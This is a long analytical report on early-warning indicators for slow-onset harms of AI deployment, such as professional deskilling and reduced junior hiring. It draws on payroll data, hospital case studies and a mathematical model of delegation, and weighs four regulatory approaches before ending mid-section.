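# Early-warning indicators for slow-onset harms of AI deployment

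## What slow-onset harms are and what makes a signal early

Slow-onset harms of AI deployment build up gradually and become visible only years after their cause. For example, a law firm might give an AI system the document review, research memos and first drafts that its graduates used to spend their first years on. The system does this work faster and more cheaply, so the firm hires fewer graduates and makes more money the same year. The quality of the work doesn't fall, because the partners who check the system's drafts once wrote hundreds of such drafts themselves. Fifteen years later those partners retire, and the firm finds few experienced lawyers to replace them because it and its competitors trained so few.

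Some firms are already hiring fewer juniors. In April 2026 the Australian Financial Review reported that the law firm MinterEllison was cutting its graduate intake, partly because of AI. It was the first major Australian firm to admit this, according to LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026). Neely (2026), in *Legal AI raises US$550m as firms cut graduate intakes*, points out that the senior partners of 2040 are this year's graduates. Birchall (2026), in *Companies risk a CFO talent crisis by automating junior finance roles*, reports a similar worry among finance chiefs. The later shortage of experienced staff is a forecast, and firms can still avoid it. Willison (2025) quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services, asking what happens to a company ten years after it replaces its juniors, when it has "no one that has built up or learned anything". Amazon is hiring 11,000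 interns and junior employees, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*.

### How slow-onset harm differs from accidents and job losses

Disaster planners already separate slow harm from sudden harm. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), in its *Definition* of disaster, describes a slow-onset disaster as one that "emerges gradually over time", such as a drought or a rise in sea level. Earthquakes and chemical explosions are sudden-onset. The time between a cause and its visible effect is called the lag. In medicine, the standard example of a long lag is asbestos, which causes cancers decades after people breathe it in.

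An AI accident has a date and usually a victim, so people can record it. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of such events, holds more than 1,200. For *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) used cases from the database only if the damage was directly linked to the system's behaviour. She notes that many harms never take the form of separate incidents, such as the effect on education of relying too much on AI. The law firm would not appear in the database either. Its AI system never malfunctioned in any unusual way, and if a lawyer misses a bad clause in 2041, it will look like that lawyer's mistake.

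Job loss is visible at once and harms the worker, while slow-onset harm appears later and falls mostly on clients, patients and the public. Either can occur without the other. The graduates whom the law firm turned away may all find good jobs elsewhere, so unemployment stays low while the profession runs short of experts. Conversely, if AI systems become reliable enough to need no human check, the people who did the checking lose their occupation, but nobody later suffers from a shortage of checkers.

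A long lag gives people time to act, but they tend to leave slow hazards alone until they become emergencies, according to *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters*. AI research also pays little attention to such harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on cognitive and mental health risks, with none on deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. They suggest this is partly because such harms are less tangible than a toxic reply and harder to identify early.

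### Why ordinary performance figures look good

A firm that watches its output will see nothing wrong for years, because the people checking the AI system learned their trade before it arrived. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in chemical plants and on flight decks. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated systems of the day, and she worried that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. She also noted that an automatic controller can hide a fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control.

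Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, applies the idea to whole professions. A firm can hire experienced people today because other firms trained them 5 to 20 years ago. He estimates that if firms stopped hiring juniors in 2023, the shortage of experienced staff would appear between 2030 and 2045. Until then, the market for senior staff would look healthy. A single firm also has little reason to look harder, because it keeps all the savings from cutting a junior post but shares the resulting shortage with every other firm that recruits from the same pool. This is the main argument for having a regulator or professional body monitor the supply of experienced staff.

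Something similar can happen to people who already have the skill. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed the first year of an AI system that plans radiation treatment for cancer, with 42 staff of a North American hospital group. Planning became 15% faster, the dose plans improved and staff felt more confident. After a few months, staff were getting worried, even though every figure on the hospital's dashboard was improving. Specialists said things like "My intuition is rusting", and one admitted to approving plans too quickly. The evidence comes from interviews, workshops and sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked, which is weaker than a test with the system switched off.

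### From intake to harm

The argument for early warning rests on a chain of causes:

1. Fewer people enter the profession, or those who enter get less practice because the AI system does the formative work.
2. Years later the profession has fewer experts, or people with senior titles who know less than their predecessors did.
3. Human checks on AI output weaken.
4. More of the AI system's errors get through.
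5. Someone suffers visible harm, or a crisis arrives that nobody on the staff can handle.

Juniors who grow up with AI do learn to check it, but Lovett distinguishes two kinds of checking to explain why weaker experts would still mean weaker checks. "Surface validation" means spotting bad formatting, contradictions and obvious nonsense, and people can learn it just by using AI. "Substantive validation" means seeing that a plausible answer is wrong for a particular patient or contract, and he argues that it takes deep knowledge of the field. A profession could lose the second kind and keep the first, and its reviews would still look thorough.

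Studies of hiring and of unaided performance (how well people do a task with the AI system off) give some evidence for the early links, but the later links are predictions. Lovett calls the decline of a whole profession "a structural prediction", "not an observed outcome". He cites an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which 80.7% of participants noticed errors in an AI system's advice, yet people went on following it. That is a problem for human oversight, but the experiment tested how people react to bad advice, not how years without practice affect them.

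This chain of events may not run to its end. Lovett cites work in which clinicians who had to engage actively with an AI system diagnosed more accurately, and he leaves open whether new kinds of apprenticeship could replace the old ones. He also assumes that AI systems will keep needing expert human checks. That is a large assumption to make over fifteen years at the present rate of progress, and it will probably fail in some professions before others.

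The delay in the middle of the chain arises because the number of experts is a stock, which changes only through the flow of yearly entries and exits. Members of a profession may work for forty years, so one year's entrants are a small part of the total, and a firm can halve its intake without much effect on headcount for a long time. A numerical cohort model can estimate when the effect will appear. *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (The Global Recruiter, 2026) reports that paralegal vacancies fell by more than 60% after 2023 while the number of qualified solicitors kept growing. Paralegals are not trainee solicitors, and this is trade press, so the example only illustrates that hiring can fall sharply while headcount grows. Average experience can also mislead, because it rises when fewer novices enter, even if the profession has stopped replacing its experts.

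### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists classify indicators by when they move relative to the economy. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook*, the manual for the main American indexes, sorts them into three groups. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, move with the economy. Leading indicators, such as new orders and housing permits, tend to turn before it. Lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, turn after it.

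Safety regulators use the same words a little differently. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), from Britain's HSE, treats a leading indicator as a routine check that people are carrying out the key safety tasks, and a lagging one as evidence that a safety outcome was not achieved. *Using Leading Indicators to Improve Safety and Health Outcomes* (2019), from the American regulator OSHA, gives the time a company takes to respond to a hazard report as an example of a leading indicator, and the injury rate as an example of a lagging one.

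A leading indicator of slow-onset harm is a measure that changes before the harm does, and early enough for action to reduce it. Being early enough is the harder condition to meet. If a specialist takes ten years to train, a warning five years before a shortage is too late for training to prevent it, though it may still leave time to delay retirements or restrict what the AI system does unsupervised. In the law firm's case, graduate intake is a leading indicator, the share of AI errors that reviewers miss this month is closer to a coincident indicator, and negligence claims are a lagging indicator.

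After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the Baker panel found that relying on "lagging, after-the-fact indicators" had impaired the company's ability to detect deterioration (Hopkins, 2009, *Thinking about process safety*). The panel also warned companies not to treat measures of personal safety as measures of process safety. A workplace with few injuries can still be close to an explosion. Similarly, good results from lawyers who work with AI are not a measure of what the lawyers know.

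An indicator's timing is separate from whether it measures exposure or outcome. An exposure measure records how much of the suspected cause is present, such as the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI systems could do or speed up. An outcome measure records the damage. Either can mislead without the other. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) includes a case study of chatbots and self-harm in which the estimated number of incidents rose between two periods, but use rose much faster, so harm per use fell. Similarly, a hospital that counts the AI errors its doctors missed also needs the number of AI-assisted cases to calculate a rate. Even a falling rate is only partly reassuring for slow-onset harm, because today's rate reflects the skills of people who trained years ago.

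### The candidate signals

The table places the main candidates on the chain.

| Signal | Link in the chain | What it would warn of |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring of junior staff | Entry | Firms are closing the posts in which people learn the work |
| Apprenticeship and trainee intake | Entry | Fewer people will qualify in the coming years |
| Age pyramid (members by age or years of experience) | Number of experts | A gap is moving up towards the senior ranks |
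| Unaided performance | Practice and skill | People can no longer do the task, or never learned it |
| Override rate (share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject) and escalation rate (share of cases they pass to a specialist) | Checking | Reviewers are approving output without examining it |
| Knowledge held by one person | Experts inside one organisation | One departure would leave nobody who can do or repair the work without the AI system |

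Hiring is the easiest of these to count, but counting it can fail to reveal the problem at all. As Lovett notes, if a firm keeps hiring juniors who then let the AI system do the thinking, employment figures stay healthy while training fails.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, describes another harm that a count of junior jobs can miss. In his economic model, people work first as novices and then as experts, and each novice ends up with the skill of the expert who trained them. The best experts have more applicants than places. Novices have no money and cannot borrow against future earnings, so they can offer a good mentor only their labour. Automation makes that labour less useful, so the best experts take fewer novices and the rest go to weaker experts. Output rises immediately and junior employment need not fall, but the next generation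 learns from worse teachers, and growth can slow. The effect reverses if automation saves experts so much supervision time that the best of them take on more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, though nobody yet has good data on where the displaced juniors go. If he is right, a regulator should record which firms and mentors train juniors as well as how many juniors there are.

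A useful indicator has to pass four tests:

- It moves early, with enough time left for a remedy.
- It tracks the harm, rising and falling with it for a reason that people understand.
- Someone can collect it repeatedly, in the same way each time.
- Somebody can act on it.

Trainee intake does well on the first, third and fourth tests, the fourth because a government can pay for more training places. Unaided performance is closer to the harm but harder to collect, because somebody has to take people off their normal work every year to test them. Repeating the tests is important. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating advanced AI, argues that only continuous monitoring after deployment can observe harms that accumulate, such as skill displacement, and that overall averages hide problems in particular groups. An AI exposure score alone does worst on the last test, because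 it may show a regulator where to look but not what anyone should do.

No candidate has yet passed the second test. Economists have been able to check their leading indicators against several recessions, and the indicators still make errors. A common rule of thumb treats three monthly falls in a row in the leading index as a recession warning. By the Conference Board's count, this rule gave four false alarms between 1959 and 1999. Requiring a fourth monthly fall removed two of them, but the signal was then associated with only three of the six recessions. The Conference Board concludes that no single series is an ideal indicator and advises reading several together. No slow-onset harm from AI has yet fully developed, so nobody can say how far ahead any of these signals moves or how often it would be wrong. Lovett presents his own list of indicators as a research agenda and says they are not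 validated instruments.

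## Four views on whether regulators should rely on early signals

Nobody has yet validated an early signal of slow-onset harm, so regulators who act early must act on unproven numbers. There are roughly four views about what regulators should do: count the people entering a profession, test the skills of those already in it, wait for clearer evidence, or protect skills now without waiting for a warning. Few people hold only one of these views. Lovett makes the fullest case for testing skills but also wants headcounts. The economist Patrick Harker thinks rising interest rates started the fall in junior hiring but argues that AI is now reducing the supply of future experts.

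### Count people

An employer that needs less junior work can immediately stop hiring graduates while keeping its experienced staff. Young workers' employment should therefore change first, and payroll companies already record it every month. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) want to catch such changes before they show up in national employment figures, then track whether they spread. They report that young workers in AI-exposed occupations are falling further behind other young workers, but do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

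The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates these figures monthly, using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. At launch, the sample covered 25,000 firms and more than 730 occupations. The sample does not represent the whole labour market, and the lab offers the dashboard as a complement to official surveys, which are more representative but may come later or give less detail about occupations. The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, writes in a research note that the purpose of measuring is to let society "shape this transformation, not merely react to it" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

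The canary in this case is a sign of job losses among other workers. Using the same figure to predict a future shortage of experts requires a further argument, that experts come from junior jobs. Harker (2026), who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia for a decade and now teaches at Wharton, makes that argument in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*. He points out that a partner had to check a first-year associate's document and often had it redone, and that a senior physician often had to retake a patient history taken by a junior doctor. This work was unproductive if judged by output, but firms paid for it because it turned juniors into seniors, and whatever the juniors produced helped cover the cost. Once an AI system can do the juniors' work, their output no longer helps cover the cost of training them, and firms invest less in them.

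If Harker is right, a fall in junior hiring reduces the later supply of experts whether AI or interest rates caused it. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, because if hiring fell due to a weak economy, it should recover when the economy does.

The British government makes a similar argument. *A snapshot of entry-level hiring in the UK* (2026), by LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit, starts from the premise that entry-level hiring affects the supply of skilled workers for years. The unit's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) says the government set up the unit partly because the evidence did not yet answer many of the questions that matter most for policy. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords that the unit monitors the labour market "in real time" to anticipate disruption.

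In the United States, politicians of both parties want better counts:

- Nine senators wrote to the statistical agencies in March 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI’s Impact* (2026). They asked for the occupations and wages of new hires and leavers, survey questions about AI, and a new group of young people for researchers to follow over many years.
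- Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper are promoting the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. It would add AI questions to federal surveys and have the Labor Department track how people move between jobs that AI affects, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).
- The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make large companies and federal agencies report layoffs related to AI. Senator Mark Warner says it will also show which workers are being retrained and where new opportunities are emerging. Senators Warner and Josh Hawley announced it in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), and a House version followed, as the Office of Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026) describes.
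- A New York bill would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce. Its sponsors were pressing the governor to sign it in the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

A count of layoffs alone would miss most of what matters for slow-onset harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many they let go. A law firm, for example, can hire half as many graduates without laying anyone off. The data on new hires by occupation that the senators requested would be far more useful.

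Even good hiring data cover only entry into a profession. According to Roll Call, Justin Heck of the skills-based hiring group Opportunity@Work told a Senate subcommittee that AI could also make it harder to advance mid-career by removing the difficult parts of jobs, where employees learn what they need for promotion. Employers would still have the same number of workers for some time.

### Test skills

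A headcount cannot show whether a junior is learning the work or passing on the AI system's answers. Lovett therefore wants to measure skill directly, and he has a theory of why a profession may stop producing new experts.

He calls a profession's shared pool of deep expertise a "cognitive commons". A commons is a resource that many people use and that nobody in particular has to maintain, such as a shared pasture. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that each herder gains by adding another animal while everyone shares the damage to the grass, so the herders ruin the pasture without meaning to. Lovett thinks professional expertise has the same structure, for three reasons:

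- Every employer depends on the pool, including those that employ few experts themselves, because they rely on outside consultants and on competent regulators.
- No employer can keep the others out. A lawyer trained at one firm can leave for a competitor.
- The pool can run down, if employers close the posts that train new experts while they go on relying on the old ones.

The comparison is imperfect because hiring a lawyer does not use up the lawyer the way grazing uses up grass. The pool of lawyers shrinks when lawyers retire and nobody has trained their replacements.

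Each firm gains by leaving the training of juniors to others. In 1964 Gary Becker distinguished skills that are useful only to the current employer from general skills that a worker can take elsewhere. Firms underinvest in general skills because competitors can hire the people they train. Suppose training a junior costs a firm $100,000, and the skill is later worth $300,000 to whoever employs the person. If 30% of trained juniors stay, the firm can expect only $90,000 back, so the skill alone doesn't justify the expense. The firm still trains juniors as long as their drafts are worth, say, $60,000 to it. Once an AI system makes those drafts worthless to the firm, the firm stops training juniors, even though the training would still create $300,000 of value for $100,000.

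Lovett calls the old arrangement "accidental alignment" because firms needed junior work done and new experts were a by-product. Harker says the purpose was to produce seniors and the juniors' output was the by-product. If Harker is right, some firms should be willing to keep training juniors at a loss, because they always valued the result. If Lovett is right, training will stop in many places unless a professional body or the state pays for it. Lovett's account fits Becker's theory better, but the real test will be how many firms keep training juniors after AI takes over their work.

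Lovett also argues that checking AI takes the same expertise that AI use may erode, a dependence he calls the "validation tether". This is his answer to the objection that if people and AI systems can do the work together, perhaps no individual needs deep knowledge any more. The objection draws on the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied how navigation teams share the thinking among several people and their instruments. Lovett replies that such teams still need people who understand what the system is doing and why. Someone has to recognise when an AI system is working outside what it does well, and a person who has learned only how to direct AI systems cannot do that reliably. As firms adopt more AI, they need more people with this expertise but cut the jobs in which people used to develop it.

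He expects the fall in the number of real experts to show up in the figures only after 10 to 20 years. A decline in what senior people know could show up sooner, in the errors they fail to catch. That is a good reason to test people's knowledge as well as count the experts.

Lovett limits his argument to fields where AI takes over the tasks beginners learned from, formal education cannot replace that experience, and employers hire from a common pool of workers. He thinks software engineering, financial analysis and legal research are the most vulnerable. He expects medicine and engineering to change more slowly because they have stricter rules on supervised practice, and nursing and the building trades to be less exposed because people learn them through physical work.

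His proposed indicators include both counts and tests. He calls deep knowledge of the field "internalized mastery" and skill at directing AI systems "distributed mastery."

| What Lovett wants to measure | Proposed indicators | Possible data |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of expertise | Entry-level employment by cohort; share of each cohort able to do the work unaided | Payroll and tax records, job postings, licensing databases |
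| Rate of renewal | How fast entrants learn to work unaided, compared with their AI-assisted level; entry-level hiring ratios | Employers' training records, professional associations, LinkedIn |
| Internalized mastery | Accuracy without AI, by experience and length of AI use | Certification data, clinical competency assessments |
| Distributed mastery | Accuracy with AI; detection of errors planted in AI output; range of tasks | Organisations' performance records, experiments |
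| Validation tether | Catch rate for plausible but wrong AI outputs, by experience and length of AI use | Clinical audits, professional examinations, quality reviews |
| Free-riding | Each firm's entry-level hiring relative to its AI adoption; spending on training | Employer surveys, financial reports, LinkedIn |

Lovett predicts that as firms adopt more AI, accuracy with AI will diverge from unaided accuracy and from catch rates for planted errors, so the gap between these measures is more informative than any one of them. Planted errors need careful design because a test full of obvious mistakes would measure only surface checking.

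Ehsan and colleagues, who followed cancer specialists through their first year with an AI planning system, explain why workplaces overlook this kind of loss. They call the early stage "asymptomatic", like a disease that has begun but that the patient cannot yet feel. Ordinary performance measures cover what the AI system adds, such as speed, but not what people lose. One hospital administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" The researchers answer that small changes in behaviour come first, then lasting loss of skill, and eventually specialists feel they have become interchangeable supervisors of a machine.

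Asymptomatic changes show in how people work, so the researchers suggest watching behaviour. One planner who used to draft three or four candidate treatment plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI system's plan. The plans remained acceptable, so quality control had nothing to flag. Other possible signals are instant approvals, approvals with no written reason, and AI-written code that a programmer accepts unedited. The framework ties each signal to a response. One oncologist's personal rule is to review a case with the AI off after approving three in a row without scrutiny.

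A regulator would find these signals harder to use than a hospital department would. Staff thought it rational to approve routine plans quickly, so a fast approval may be a good decision. The people who keep the records also have a stake in what they show. One team used its log of the AI system's errors to prevent a staff cut, and a physicist described such records as "quality metrics that double as survival tools". The log may have been accurate, but staff who expect a regulator or a manager to read it may record things differently. A test with the AI system off is slower and more expensive, but its results are harder to dispute.

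### Wait for clearer evidence

People who want to wait mostly accept that junior hiring has weakened, but they doubt that regulators know why. Drawing on work by Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, Harker notes that job postings in the most AI-exposed occupations peaked in March 2022, when the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Other critics blame overhiring by technology firms or distortions from the pandemic, and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo thinks employers are doing little hiring or firing of anyone, according to Fortune (2026). British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* adds remote work to the possible causes. In Britain, LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit found entry-level hiring falling roughly in line with the rest of the market.

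Brynjolfsson answered the critics in Fortune by saying, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." A persistent fall in junior posts matters for the supply of experts, but persistence alone does not show that AI caused it. A regulator who blames AI for the effect of interest rates could restrict useful systems without bringing back any junior posts.

Regulators can prepare to learn more while they wait. Liya Palagashvili, who directs labour policy research at the Mercatus Center, told the Senate subcommittee that early evidence "does not yet show broad AI-driven employment loss". Roll Call reports that she wants statisticians to link firms' survey answers about AI to their hiring and wages, so that researchers can compare firms that use it with firms that do not. She also wants employers to add occupations to the wage records they already file, and she wants a timely count of people starting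 to work for themselves. Such data would help to separate the explanations, whereas watching the same hiring figures for longer might not. Harker is less hopeful. He thinks overlapping shocks are impossible to separate in real time, and he points out that employers and governments have to make expensive decisions anyway.

A second reason to wait is that people adapt. Lovett himself cites research on workers' capacity to adapt to displacement. A shortage of experts would also raise their pay, which would draw more people into the profession and give firms a reason to train them. This works well if training takes a year, but if it takes ten, the new experts won't be ready until a decade after the shortage begins and pay rises.

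False alarms can also do harm. When a government subsidises training because of a misleading signal, it spends public money, and young people spend several years preparing for work that may not exist. If AI is improving quickly in the same occupation, the trainees could qualify just as demand for them disappears. If regulators raise several false alarms, people may also ignore their next warning.

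Finally, lost skills do no harm if nobody needs them. Few people can extract a square root by hand, and calculators have made that harmless. Lovett accepts that if AI systems become fully reliable on their own, the problem will be displaced workers rather than a shortage of expertise. If AI systems in some profession no longer need expert checks by 2035, most of the shortage he expects there between 2030 and 2045 will do no harm. A regulator who plans only for the shortage ignores this possibility.

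Ehsan and colleagues say "Better AI later" is not a plan, because markets, data and rules change faster than AI models mature. That is a weak reply when the models are changing so fast. A better one is that somebody has to establish when the checks are no longer necessary. This is easy where results come quickly, since anyone can compare a weather forecast with the weather. It is much harder for a contract clause that will matter in fifteen years, or a cancer treatment whose side effects take a decade to appear. Until the results arrive, only people who understand the work can judge the system, so a profession would need its experts for at least that long.

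### Protect skills before any warning

Waiting is reasonable if people can rebuild a lost skill once they notice that they need it. If they cannot, a warning that comes after the point of no return is useless. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model in which this can happen. It has three main quantities, each between 0 and 1: human capability (H), the share of tasks that people delegate to AI (D), and the capability of the AI system compared with a human expert (K). Two equations describe how capability and delegation change over time:

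dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

The capability equation has two parts, learning and forgetting. People learn faster if they do more of the tasks themselves and if they already have some skill to build on. A small constant, ε, lets someone with no skill start learning slowly. Forgetting increases with delegation. In the delegation equation, people hand over more work when the AI system is better than they are and when others are doing the same. The constants α, β, γ and δ set the speed of learning, forgetting, adoption and social influence.

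These equations can produce a vicious circle in which people who delegate more get less practice, fall further behind the AI system, and so have more reason to delegate. As long as K is below 1, there are two stable outcomes. Depending on where they start, people either keep their full capability and delegate nothing, or lose all of it and delegate everything.

Park and colleagues then simulated groups of 100 people over 200 steps, with some randomness and with the AI system failing 5% of the time. When K was below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It was 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and 0.16 at a K of 0.90. They call a K of about 0.85 the critical threshold because capability fell most steeply there. The threshold ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when they varied their assumptions. The "enrichment paradox" of the title is that a better AI system can leave people much less capable. The name comes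 from ecology, where richer food supplies can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

To estimate K for real systems, they divided AI benchmark scores by experts' scores. This put GPT-4's K at 0.86 in March 2023. They treat these figures as upper bounds because benchmarks may overstate competence at real work. But if the threshold exists and their estimate of it is roughly right, AI systems passed it before most regulators started looking for it, and mandatory protection is already overdue.

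Nobody has observed such a threshold. Park and colleagues call it "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact". They took forgetting rates from studies of students, endoscopists, GPS users and pilots, but used a single figure from each, so the fit could not test the shape of the model. They also fitted the capability equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption to represent delegation. The equation fitted well with only three parameters, but many things affect school scores, and the data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

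The results also depend on strong assumptions. In the main model, a delegated task gives no practice, however carefully the person checks the result. Lovett thinks that working with AI can build expertise if people make their own attempt first and then must question and justify the answer. The main model also has only one skill, so people cannot use the time they save to get better at something else. In a version with two skills, using the saved time this way raised total capability slightly, until the AI system could do both.

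The claim that the loss is almost irreversible is weaker than it looks. Park and colleagues give the timescale for recovery from near zero as about 1/(αε), which is 100/α with their value of ε, but that describes only the slow start. If delegation stops completely, their learning equation takes people from zero to half of full capability in about 4.6/α, because each gain in skill speeds up the next. People in the model stay trapped because they keep delegating, and regulators can influence that. Real professions could still recover more slowly than the equation implies, because it leaves out teachers, and a profession that has lost its experts has nobody to train new ones.

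The model does imply an early warning. Near a tipping point, the forces that return a system to normal weaken, so the system takes longer to recover from disturbances and its measurements vary more. In a hospital, clinicians might need longer to regain their usual unaided performance after a period of heavy AI use, and their scores might vary more from one test to the next. Detecting either change would take a long series of comparable tests, and the signs could also fail to appear. Park and colleagues attribute the threshold in their simulations to chance events that push people over the boundary while the good outcome is still stable, and such a jump can come with little warning.

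Park and colleagues propose requiring people to do a fixed share of their tasks without AI, a remedy that doesn't depend on early warning. In the simulation with K at 0.90, one AI-free day in five raised average capability from 0.16 to 0.31. They correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people still end up with less than a third of what they could have. The average rose above 0.5, the level they treat as resilient, only with two AI-free days in five. They estimate that people lose about 20% of their productivity on each AI-free day, so one such day a week would reduce weekly output by about 4%, which is roughly what a profession would lose if the precaution turned out to be unnecessary.

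The American aviation regulator already recommends more manual flying during quiet phases of flight. Lovett suggests AI-free learning spaces for beginners, and the clinicians in Ehsan's workshops proposed monthly drills with the AI off. These measures make sense whether or not a threshold exists, as long as skills fade without practice and are slow to rebuild, and the practice is a small burden compared with the errors it might prevent. The sessions could also serve as regular tests, which would give regulators the data on unaided performance that they lack.

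### Where the four views part

The disagreement comes down to nine questions:

1. Is AI behind the fall in hiring of young workers? If interest rates explain most of it, hiring should recover and the case for waiting is stronger.
2. Do apprenticeship, trainee and student numbers give warning? They are closer to the future supply of experts than general employment is, but they also respond to funding and fashion.
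3. How long before fewer entrants mean too few experts? A long delay makes it more important to count entrants now, but it also gives AI systems more time to become reliable.
4. Does working with AI weaken people's skill without it? If it does not, there is little reason for compulsory practice.
5. Do overrides, escalations and near misses reveal weakening human checks? A fall in overrides could mean that reviewers have become careless or that the AI system has improved.
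6. How can anyone measure an organisation's loss of knowledge? An organisation may become unable to work without its AI system even if the wider profession still has plenty of experts.
7. What can existing statistics show? Counting people is cheap only if somebody already collects the right numbers.
8. What does public-health surveillance teach about long-delayed harms? Health authorities have had to act on exposures whose effects took decades to appear.
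9. When should a signal lead to action? The answer depends on how costly a false alarm is compared with a late response, and on whether people can recover what they have lost.

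## Is AI behind the fall in hiring of young workers?

Employment of young Americans in AI-exposed jobs has fallen well behind, at least in the firms that economists can observe most closely, but it is much less clear that AI is the reason. The main evidence comes from the payroll records used in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They released the paper in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data up to June 2026.

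### What the payroll records show

ADP runs payroll for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. The economists followed a fixed set of those firms from January 2021, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. This prevents new ADP customers from distorting the trend, but leaves out start-ups and firms that closed. Large firms and people in exposed jobs make up a larger share of the sample than of the whole economy.

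Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, mainly using scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which tasks a person could do in half the time with generative AI, then calculated a score for each occupation. In *AI and Labor Market Trends*, a set of slides for the California Senate, Chandar (2026) lists programmers, proofreaders and translators among the most exposed, and bus mechanics and power-line installers among the least. AI systems can do far more now than when GPT-4 gave these ratings, but the study depends only on the order of the occupations, and five other exposure measures give similar results.

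The paper reports six facts:

1. There are no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.
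3. The gap has widened steadily since August 2025.
4. Employers are hiring fewer young people, and departures have not risen.
5. The declines are in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it as a helper, employment is flat or rising.
6. Base pay has hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Only about half of the 19% gap comes from lost jobs in exposed occupations, and the rest comes from job growth in other occupations. Suppose exposed occupations (the top two fifths) and other occupations each employed 1,000 people aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. By June 2026, the exposed group had shrunk by about 11%, to 890, and the other had grown by about 10%, to 1,100. Dividing 890 by 1,100 gives about 0.81, a gap of 19%. If more young people became home health aides for reasons unrelated to AI, the gap would widen even if exposed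 occupations lost no young workers.

The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) gave a headline figure of a 13% relative decline, which the November 2025 version raised to 16%. Both figures came from regressions that allowed for shocks affecting a whole firm. The 19% figure uses a different measure, so the three numbers do not show a trend. On the new measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

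The economists prefer the new measure because it requires no modelling choices, but it does less to rule out other causes, such as young people in exposed jobs happening to work for firms already in trouble. The within-firm estimates still point to a decline, but they became more sensitive to technical choices after the economists improved their data processing.

### Why a fall in hiring could be an early sign

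Since 2022, American workers of all ages have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs. Among young workers, this decline has been at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in others. The employment gap between those occupations and the rest therefore comes from hiring, and a count of layoffs would miss it.

A cut in hiring reduces the number of workers aged 22 to 25 long before it noticeably shrinks a whole profession, because everyone in that age group leaves it within four years. Hiring at these ages could therefore be a leading indicator of a shortage of experts, provided that the missing recruits do not simply start a few years later.

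Late starters have shown little sign of catching up so far. In July 2026, employment of people aged 26 to 30 in highly exposed jobs was 2.1% lower than a year earlier, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Canaries dashboard. For those aged 22 to 25 it was 3% lower, the 34th month in a row of year-over-year decline. Employment of the same age group in the least exposed jobs was flat. ADP Research had reported a 4.3% fall for exposed young workers in June, so a single month's change means little.

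The pattern is less clear in the dashboard's October update, which separates men and women. Over the past year, employment of young women fell by 5.4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth, so something other than AI exposure is evidently reducing their employment too. Employment of young men fell by 3.1% in the most exposed fifth and rose by 1.1% in the least exposed fifth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes all these figures as correlations.

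### Interest rates, remote work and education

AI-exposed occupations differ from the rest in many ways, some of which could explain the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then adjusting for one difference at a time. The table gives their results for workers aged 22 to 25 between November 2022 and June 2026, in firms they could follow from 2018.

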